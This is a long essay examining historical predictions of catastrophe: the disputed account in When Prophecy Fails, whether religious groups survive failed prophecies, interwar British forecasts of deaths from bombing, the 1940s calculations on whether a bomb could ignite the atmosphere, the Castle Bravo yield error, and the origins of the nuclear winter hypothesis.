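According to the book, the group briefly sought publicity in August and September, then avoided attention and turned away most reporters. On 20 December the believers gathered at Martin's house, where they removed all metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". No saucer came, and early the next morning Martin announced a new message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members then contacted the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope for a late rescue.

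Festinger attributed this behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Giving up the belief would remove the discomfort, but that is hard for someone like Laughead, who had lost his job for promoting it. Winning converts can also ease the discomfort, because a belief seems more plausible when more people share it.

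The three psychologists expected this only of believers who met certain conditions. The person had to hold the belief deeply, have taken steps that were hard to undo and have fellow believers for support. The belief also had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believer had to recognise that it had been refuted. They applied the theory to the Millerites and suggested that it could explain why the first Christians preached so energetically after the crucifixion. Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* followed in 1957, and the theory became one of the best known in social psychology.

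### Kelly's evidence from the archive

Kelly (2025) rejects nearly all of this account in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, using UFO magazines from the period and the researchers' own notes, some of which come from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers.

The group was recruiting long before December. In April and May 1954 Martin recorded several messages instructing her to spread the news. The book says that apparently none of the fifty or more recipients of Laughead's first letter published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse* magazine, alongside an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. According to the researchers' notes, Martin complained that the local police were persecuting her over her work with high school students, and said that her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits.

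Some of Kelly's other examples are less useful. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Festinger could have counted this as a response to failure. Kelly replies that the book applies that standard inconsistently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of a period of little recruiting. When she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, the book presents it as a sign of how hard she was now trying to win converts.

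The researchers also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was a favourite son of God. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken, pretending to struggle with his faith, asked for help. Laughead gave a long speech, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took it as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, began writing, and produced the message about the cancelled flood. We cannot know what she would have written without his involvement.

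The paid observers interfered too. One of them, Liz Williams, won the Laugheads' trust by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later pretended to channel messages from extraterrestrials. When a psychologist from the university came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop. A university administrator also told the psychologist to drop the case.

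Kelly's account of the aftermath is harder to assess. The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Kelly calls this a recantation, but Martin was denying that she had ever held the belief, not admitting that it was false. Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", an example of what Melton calls spiritualization. Kelly found no formal recantation by either of the Laugheads, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer, this time on the word of a medium from Detroit.

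Kelly's claim that they stopped promoting the flood prophecy is better supported. Martin kept channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, none of which defends or even describes the prophecy. She and the Laugheads abandoned the prediction but kept their belief in extraterrestrial messages. Kelly argues that only the prediction matters, because Festinger and his colleagues judged the Millerites by their belief in Miller's date, not their belief in Christianity.

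*When Prophecy Fails* attributes the group's collapse to outside pressure. Martin fled Illinois under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. That pressure could well have broken up a group that still believed, so the collapse is weaker evidence of lost faith than Martin's later silence, which lasted long after the danger had passed.

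Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the authors deliberately misled their readers. The notes strongly support the charges about earlier recruiting and interference. Intent is harder to prove, but Festinger's second book makes an innocent explanation difficult. According to the first book, 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, but only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could "hardly be called members". A year later, Festinger wrote that the group had 25 to 30 members who "believed completely".

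Defenders of dissonance theory have answered a 2025 *New Yorker* article that used the case to question the theory. The psychologist Harmon-Jones complained that the article left out criticisms from two experts its author had consulted. In the reply, as quoted in Briefly's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the defenders cite a large body of other research and deny that the theory ever predicted that belief always intensifies, or lasts for ever, after a failure. This is a fair defence of the theory, which never depended on one group in Illinois, but not of the book, which presented Martin's group as meeting its conditions.

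### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Later researchers looked for the same burst of recruiting and generally did not find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread their prophecies, decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. They made no extra effort to win converts. Kelly cites the study as a failed replication, which is right about recruiting, but the members kept their faith, as Melton's fuller summary makes clear.

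Other groups fared worse. Robert Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. Joseph Zygmunt (1970) and Richard Singelenberg (1989) both found that failed predictions hurt recruiting by the Jehovah's Witnesses.

In 1985, Melton had already rejected the claim about recruiting, partly because Martin's group had sought press attention before the flood date as well as after. But he also argued that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups, because a prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships. Dawson (1999) reviewed the case studies and likewise concluded that many groups survive a failed prediction.

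Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that this conclusion results from survivorship bias. A group that lasts leaves members, buildings and archives for scholars to study, while a group that dissolves in a month may leave nothing. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 groups collapse, and that scholars hear of half the surviving groups but only one in twenty of the collapsed ones. They will know of ten survivors and four collapses, and will conclude that about 70% of groups survive when the true figure is 20%.

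Kelly argues that collapse is the most common outcome even among the published cases, once somebody checks them. Dawson lists Martin's group as having survived "for a time", although it broke up almost at once. He also counts a Canadian group as a survivor, although his own source described it as defunct. Part of this dispute is about how long a group must last to count as surviving. Nobody has a list of all the groups that ever set a date, so the true survival rate is unknown.

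Kelly also finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when they rely on a leader's private revelations. This fits Melton's argument. A disappointed Millerite could reject Miller's calculations and still trust the Bible, whereas a follower of Martin had mainly her word that the flood would come.

### Whether believers in doom update

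Believers in doom sometimes change their minds, though people often dismiss predictions of catastrophe on the ground that they never do. *When Prophecy Fails* seemed to be the best evidence for that generalization, but it is no longer strong enough to support it. Miller admitted his error, some of Edson's companions went home at dawn, and the Millerites became harder to persuade with each new date. The followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who died in 1814 after a false pregnancy that was supposed to produce a divine child, also learned from failed predictions. One of her successors explained that the child had gone straight to heaven and would return in 1820. When it didn't, he lost his credibility to a rival who gave no date.

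The evidence does support the narrower complaint that believers often give up the date but keep the worldview that produced it, sometimes in a form that no event could refute. People who don't believe in doom do this too. The forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues made a bold prediction, saw it fail, reinterpreted the evidence and campaigned to spread their theory.

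A group's behaviour is also a poor guide to what its individual members think. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, which relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, describes how a group can become more extreme because its doubters leave, even while everybody is losing confidence. If five members are 90% sure and five are 40% sure, the average is 65%. If the doubters then leave and each of the others drops to 80%, the average rises to 80%.

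How much a person should update depends on what she predicted. Someone who was certain of a flood on 21 December had to abandon that belief on 22 December. Someone who thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and a 2% chance of striking in any year if it is, should lower her 50% only to about 49.5% after one quiet year and to about 40% after twenty. She may look as stubborn as a Millerite even though she is updating correctly. Forecasters who predicted mass famine in the 1970s cannot justify so small an update this way, because they gave a date.

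## The fear that bombers would end civilisation, 1918 to 1945

Between the world wars, British officials used simple arithmetic and the casualties of past air raids to calculate that German bombers could kill hundreds of thousands of people within two months. Some politicians and novelists expected civilisation itself to collapse. William Miller had also used simple arithmetic to predict the date of the end of the world, but he took his numbers from the Book of Daniel.

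The historian Brett Holman describes this fear in *Facing Armageddon* (2008), a talk on his blog Airminded. People expected a "knock-out blow", in which a huge fleet of bombers would attack London with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas at the start of the next war and force Britain to surrender within days or weeks. Most versions ended with Britain losing the war, but in the extreme ones trade, transport and public order broke down and civilisation collapsed.

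### The debate of November 1932

On 10 November 1932, the House of Commons debated a Labour motion calling for immediate and universal disarmament. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1932), Labour's deputy leader, Clement Attlee, told MPs that no defence against air attack existed. He believed that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out", and he wanted to put civil aviation under international control because he thought nobody could restrain air forces while each nation kept its own airliners.

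Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a former prime minister, closed the debate for the government. He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street, because "the bomber will always get through". Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, he argued, so the defenders of a large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, much of it perhaps full of cloud. He said the only defence was to kill more women and children than the enemy did, and faster. According to the *Times* report of the speech, which Airminded reproduces, Baldwin ended by telling the young that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that they alone would be responsible.

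Baldwin still saw a slim chance of preventing this. He wanted to abolish air forces if governments could find a way to control civil aviation. The House rejected Labour's motion by 402 votes to 44, but the two sides hardly disagreed about what bombers could do. Airminded's *It’s that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin cited his own phrase as proof that Britain needed an air force equal to its rivals', while Labour cited it as proof that such air forces were futile. Winston Churchill agreed in March 1933 that air power might end either war or civilisation. According to the press report *Discussion in the House of Commons*, he complained that Baldwin had alarmed people without offering a solution.

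Novelists had already imagined worse. Stapledon's (1930) future history, *Last and First Men*, has a part titled "Europe Murdered". In the novel, poison gas kills everyone in Europe, but people elsewhere survive, and seventeen more human species follow over the ages. In the 1934 novel *Invasion from the Air*, eight hundred enemy aircraft break through to bomb and gas British cities. The film *Things to Come* (1936), adapted from a book by H. G. Wells, shows a gas attack on a city much like London. Wells argued that total war had to destroy modern society before experts could build a utopian world state.

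### How officials calculated the death toll

The social historian Richard Titmuss (1950) reconstructed the government's forecast from its files in *Problems of Social Policy*, a volume of the official history of the war. He explains where the numbers came from in the chapter *The Expected Attack*.

The Air Staff calculated a casualty rate from sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which killed 270 people and injured 818. It estimated that the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs in those raids, which gives about 52 casualties per ton. It rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

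They then estimated how many bombs an enemy could drop. In 1924 they expected 100 tons on London on the first day, falling to 50 tons a day, and in 1934 they expected up to 150 tons a day. In 1937, alarmed by how fast Germany was building aircraft, they raised the figure to 644 tons a day. They reached it by assuming that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day, then subtracting a third for attacks on France and more for bad weather, breakdowns and British defences. They also thought that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

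The last step was to multiply 644 tons of bombs a day by sixty days and by 50 casualties per ton, which gave about 1.9 million casualties. Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences* that in 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed 600,000 deaths and 1.2 million injuries over sixty days.

His chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* gives the actual figures, which allow a comparison.

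| | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | 62,464 in the whole war | About 10 times |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 | About 3 times, later 4 |
| Deaths per ton across the country | About 17 | About 0.9 | About 19 times |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war | No single factor, since the periods differ |

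Titmuss attributes the forecast's error more to its casualty rate than to its tonnage. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom over the whole war, roughly twice what the sixty-day forecast implied, but the forecast was still ten times too high because each ton killed so few people. The assumed rate of 50 casualties per ton was about three times too high even for crowded cities, and officials applied it to every bomb, regardless of where it fell. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in areas with more than forty people per acre, but only about 3 in areas with fewer than five.

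Forecasters also greatly overestimated the speed of the attack, so their monthly casualty figures were even less accurate. Holman compares a 1938 forecast of over a million people dead or seriously wounded per month with the actual figure of about 16,000 in September 1940, the worst month of the war.

### Why the casualty rate was wrong

The rate came from a small, poor sample. According to Titmuss, 130 of the 1,088 casualties came from British anti-aircraft shells and another 28 from a rush to a shelter. The official air history put the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons, not 21. These corrections alone lower the rate to about 38 casualties per ton. By 1937 most senior civil servants who used the figure of 50 no longer knew where it came from.

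Evidence from the Spanish Civil War at first worsened British planners' overestimate of bombing casualties. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, so the Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a rate of 72 casualties per ton. About six months later, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, which gave only 17.2 casualties per ton, within the range British cities would later experience. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners saw the new figure or how seriously they took it.

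Officials based their estimates on the worst raids partly on purpose, because they had a duty to prepare for the worst. But Titmuss observes that others came to treat these statements of what was possible as statements of fact. A hospital planner given a figure of 50 needs to know whether it is the most likely rate or a pessimistic one.

Preparation probably explains some of the gap too. Across Britain, the rate fell from 16 casualties per ton of bombs in the First World War to about 4 in the Second, so a bad sample of London raids cannot be the only reason. By 1940 many people had shelters, and many children had left the cities. Titmuss lists the government's protective measures among the likely causes, but he does not estimate how many lives they saved.

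The experts' psychological forecast failed more completely. In 1938 a committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had caused no marked increase in acute mental illness. When the bombing came, psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted, according to The Spectator's review of Titmuss (1950).

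Officials underestimated how many homes each ton of bombs would damage, and the number of homeless people surprised them. By June 1941 the raids had driven about 2.25 million people from their homes, at least temporarily. Planners had prepared for mass death and panic, and had given much less thought to housing survivors.

### What the forecasters got right

The forecasters were right that the next war would bring large-scale attacks on cities. German bombers attacked London on 57 consecutive nights from 7 September 1940. British and American bombers later did far more damage. Germany's most effective bomber, the Ju 88, carried up to 2.5 tons of bombs, while the British Lancaster could carry about 10.

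The attacks on Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo came close to what people had imagined for London. By common estimates, the raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed 35,000 to 40,000 people, and the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed around 100,000 in one night. Holman puts the deaths in Dresden in February 1945 at about 30,000, though some later estimates are lower. The British forecast of 600,000 deaths in sixty days amounted to 10,000 a day for the whole country. Tokyo lost about ten times that number in one night, but no city lost 10,000 people a day for two months.

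Even these attacks did not cause the social collapse that Baldwin and Attlee feared. Germany fought on for nearly three months after Dresden. Tokyo's population passed its prewar level within about a decade. The forecasters understood how destructive a bomber fleet could become, but wrongly expected Germany to have one by 1939. Their larger mistake was to assume that a society could not survive the destruction of its cities.

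### What the forecast caused

Officials based their plans on their own forecasts of the bombing. In 1931 a committee on evacuation saw its main task as preventing a panicked flight from London, and suggested a police cordon around the city. But in 1939 only 45% of the expected number left under the official scheme. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would require 20 million square feet of timber a month, and in April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

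The fear also affected foreign policy, though it is hard to say how much. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. Harold Macmillan, a backbench MP in 1938 and later prime minister, compared how people thought about air war then with how they thought about nuclear war in 1966. Both men were looking back, and Churchill had opposed appeasement. Governments had other reasons to avoid a confrontation, including the cost of rearming during an economic recovery. The forecast probably made appeasement more attractive, but we can't conclude that ministers would have fought in 1938 without it.

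The same fear helped Britain defend itself. In the early 1930s, defenders usually detected bombers only when they crossed the coast, about 50 miles from London, which left fighters very little time to climb and find them. Researchers investigating an electromagnetic "death ray" found that radio waves could detect aircraft instead. By 1939 a chain of radar stations could detect aircraft 120 miles away, which increased the warning time to 30 to 40 minutes. Baldwin's geometric argument was reasonable in 1932, but he treated a limit of current technology as permanent. Holman argues that radar came in time only because people were worried enough to look hard for a solution.

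### Was this the first popular technological apocalypse?

Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that the fear of technology destroying civilisation first became popular right after the First World War, when it "abruptly dominated public discourse". Victorians had worried about running out of coal, but he says this worry made almost no impression on the general public.

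Holman's research supports the claim that the fear was not widespread earlier. Wells described airships burning New York in *The War in the Air* (1908), but Airminded's *Quiet quitting H.G. Wells* argues that his readers did not generally share that fear. In 1909 and 1913 many people in Britain thought they saw German airships overhead. They worried about spying and attacks on dockyards, but there is very little evidence that they expected the airships to bomb them.

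"Abruptly" is harder to defend. In his doctoral thesis, *The Next War in the Air*, Holman (2009) finds that several writers proposed the knock-out blow during the war, and that it became a consensus in the 1920s and was close to an orthodoxy by the 1930s. Landau-Taylor's quotations from interwar writers and politicians all date from 1930 to 1932, more than a decade after the armistice. They show what educated people said in public, which may differ from what most people believed, and for most of the period there were no opinion polls to check. His claim is sound for Britain if it means that the fear grew over about fifteen years, but he has not shown that the fear took hold at once throughout the West.

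War experience explains this timing better than inherited religion, the source that the secularisation thesis would suggest. Britain was at least as Christian in 1908 as in 1932, so Christianity alone cannot explain why the fear spread when it did. The raids can explain the timing, because officials took their casualty rate directly from them and ordinary Londoners remembered them. *The Next War in the Air* (2014), the book version of Holman's thesis, describes dozens of letters about the raids that the *Evening News* published in early 1935. One woman recalled practising air-raid drills under her school desk. The paper paid a guinea for the most interesting letter each day, which favoured dramatic stories, but the writers were remembering real attacks.

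German bombing killed only 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War. People who predicted that bombers would end civilisation had to extrapolate from improvements in aircraft and assume that society was fragile. Holman traces the belief in a fragile society partly to wealthier Britons' fear of the working-class crowd, which had grown since the Russian Revolution. The artist James Boswell's drawings for *Invasion from the Air* show rioters fighting troops in a ruined London.

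Religion's influence is easier to see in the language. T. A. Rickard, whose 1932 history of metals Landau-Taylor quotes, compared modern civilisation to the Gadarene swine of the Gospels, which rushed down a slope to their deaths. But his argument rested on a series of ancient empires, each conquered by the next, and he could have made it without the Bible. *Things to Come* is closer to the Christian story because a better world follows the destruction, whereas Baldwin did not promise one.

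## Nuclear weapons: the burning atmosphere and nuclear winter

Baldwin predicted the ruin of Europe without promising that anything better would follow. The philosopher Günther Anders, who fled Germany in 1933, thought that nuclear weapons had made such an ending possible for the whole world. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019), an essay translated into English after his death, he called it a "naked apocalypse", meaning a downfall that does not lead to a new and better state.

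### An end with nothing after it

Like Löwith, Anders saw Christian patterns in modern politics. He thought communists had turned the apocalypse into the revolution and the kingdom of God into the classless society, while believers in gradual progress had kept the kingdom but dropped the apocalypse, expecting the world to improve without a break. He argued that hardly anyone had imagined the apocalypse without the kingdom except natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe, though Mary Shelley had done so too.

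Anders compared people living after 1945 with the first Christians. Both lived in a period that might end at any time, and both had to explain to scoffers why the end had not yet come. But the Christians expected God to end the world and considered this good news. After Hiroshima, humans could end it with their own products, and nobody expected anything to follow. Anders concluded that the task was to prevent the end, whereas the apostles had tried to keep people believing it would come.

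Anders also warned against mistaking "not yet" for "never". He complained that people were already treating survival through the first years of the atomic age as proof that humanity could live with the bomb. Survival does not prove that, but it is evidence against very high estimates of the yearly risk. Anders left little room for revising estimates in this way. He held that humanity will live in "the time of the end" permanently, because people cannot lose the ability to destroy themselves. This shows that the danger will last, but it does not establish how large the danger is.

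Brewer (2026) observes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* that philosophers concerned with existential risk are now rediscovering Anders. Anders took it for granted that a nuclear war could leave nothing behind. Whether it could depends on physics, the climate and food. Scientists have studied two ways it might happen, a bomb setting fire to the atmosphere and smoke from burning cities blocking the sun.

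### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the bomb gave the public a simpler image of the danger. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin in 1945, and it introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. Midnight stands for the apocalypse, and the countdown imitates the one before a nuclear explosion. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight, mainly because that setting looked good on the cover.

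The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the clock every year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The members rely on their collective judgement about the state of the world, not a published formula. On 27 January 2026 they moved the clock forward four seconds, to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists their main reasons as expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation.

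The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). The time remaining has since fallen by a factor of twelve, but the board does not claim that catastrophe has become twelve times as likely. The clock is also slow to respond to events. It stayed at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 because the crisis began and ended between two settings.

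Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the Doomsday Clock's "85 seconds" because the setting doesn't state a probability. The clock is better understood as a warning from well-informed people who want governments to act. They may be right, but the setting adds no evidence beyond the reasons they give for it.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the neighbouring air until its nitrogen fused as well, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

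Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe how the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed further experiments. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, meanwhile worked through the problem himself. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

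The Germans apparently had the same worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stay under control, and Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a "glowing star".

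At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, who concluded that ignition could not happen. By July 1945 the idea had become a joke. Hours before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb, Enrico Fermi took bets on whether it would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, was displeased but later decided that Fermi had calmed people's nerves.

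Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They started from the principle that any fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from the reaction than it loses.

To estimate the gain, they considered the collisions they thought most dangerous, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. They assumed that every such reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from that particular break-up. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed that the nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, ignoring the electrical repulsion that usually keeps them apart.

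The loss comes mainly from electrons. The hot nuclei share their energy with the electrons around them, and the electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes from the heated region instead of keeping it hot. The authors summarised the comparison in one ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The calculated factor stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. That is a thin margin, but 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, and Wiescher and Langanke note that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million.

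"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also estimates how large a bomb would have to be to reach the dangerous temperature. It would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, since too many of the energetic particles would escape from a smaller one. Even if all the bomb's energy went into the air, this would require the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a large enough ball of hot air, the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off more of the electrons' energy, which would help to stop the reaction.

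"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses the more dangerous assumption wherever there was uncertainty. British officials had also used pessimistic figures to forecast deaths from bombing, but with less useful results. A forecast of disaster may simply reflect the pessimistic assumptions behind it, but if such assumptions still lead to the conclusion that nothing will happen, more realistic ones would only strengthen that conclusion.

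### What the report left open

Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself in the atmosphere, and they did not claim to have proved ignition impossible. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work highly desirable.

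The worry grew as nuclear testing expanded. In 1946, before the US Navy's tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the physicist Percy Bridgman feared that an underwater explosion might start fusion in the sea. Water is denser than air and contains far more hydrogen. Hydrogen bombs later released up to a thousand times as much energy as earlier bombs.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurements. They found that fusion was less likely than Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed, so the safety margin was wider than calculated.

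In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

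Wiescher and Langanke cite the Tsar Bomba as experimental confirmation that the conditions for igniting the atmosphere had not been reached. This evidence has a weakness because nobody would have survived to record an ignition. The Oak Ridge measurements avoid this problem because, if nitrogen had fused more easily than expected, the experimenters would have seen it in their detector readings.

### The "three in a million" figure

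Many accounts of the Trinity test give a probability that it would end the world, usually about three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Compton tells Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck adds that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

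In Buck's article, three in a million is the highest risk Compton would have accepted, and the calculated risk is an unstated number just below it. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in the *Bulletin* as though physicists had calculated it. In Horgan's account of the interview, the figure has become one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". LA-602 supports him to the extent that it contains no probability. Nobody can convert its safety factor of 1.6 into a probability without estimating how likely the calculation is to be wrong. But Bethe did not witness Compton's conversation with Buck, so he could not know exactly what Compton had told her.

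Bethe was also more cautious soon after the war than in 1991, when he told Horgan that he had been completely certain at Trinity. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that it "seems extremely unlikely" that bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In the *Bulletin*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken".

In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Still, he was right about the state of the evidence. In July 1945 the physicists had strong grounds for thinking ignition extremely unlikely, but the measurements that justify calling it impossible came later.

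### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers overlooked

Weapons physicists did make a serious error about fusion nine years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 5 or 6 megatons. It released 15, the largest American explosion ever, and the fallout seriously contaminated neighbouring atolls, according to the military news site Warrior Maven. Radioactive ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of its crew died that September.

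According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2015), the designers wrongly claimed that a reaction involving an isotope of lithium would not matter. The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. The designers relied on lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium.

About 60% of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. *Lithium fission energy* (Sitaker, 2016) explains that they assumed a lithium-7 nucleus would absorb a neutron and then take seconds to decay, far too long to affect an explosion. Instead, energetic neutrons broke it up almost at once into tritium, a helium nucleus and another neutron. The tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in the bomb.

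Bravo's designers understood fusion far better than anyone had in 1942, but they still overlooked a reaction in their own fuel. Their mistake is a good reason not to trust a calculation merely because experts made it. Anyone who estimates a small risk should therefore allow for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

But the mistake does not show that the ignition calculation was equally fragile. Bravo's designers assumed that an unfamiliar reaction would contribute nothing, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that an unmeasured reaction would happen at every opportunity. A threefold error in a bomb's yield would have made no difference to the ignition calculation. An error that large in the reaction rate would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but only at a temperature more than ten thousand times higher than a bomb produces in air.

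### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the earth enough to destroy harvests. Scientists have observed something similar to each step on a smaller scale, so the hypothesis does not require any unknown nuclear reaction.

Nuclear winter begins when nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Most smoke stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out within days or weeks. But if a fire is intense enough, its plume can carry soot up to the stratosphere, where there is no rain. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air, and the air rises and lifts the soot higher. The soot can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land below. Growing seasons shorten, rainfall declines, and harvests fail even in countries that no bomb has hit.

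The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product of several quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne of fuel burned × share lofted above the rain

British officials forecast air-raid casualties with the same kind of multiplication, and errors compound in the same way. If all five quantities are too high by a factor of two, the answer is too high by a factor of 32, and the same applies if they are all too low.

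Paul Crutzen, the atmospheric chemist who later named the Anthropocene, helped originate the nuclear winter hypothesis, as *Exchanging Fire* notes. In 1982 he and John Birks argued in the environmental journal *Ambio* that smoke from a nuclear war could darken much of the Northern Hemisphere. They focused on forest and oil fires, and other scientists soon added burning cities.

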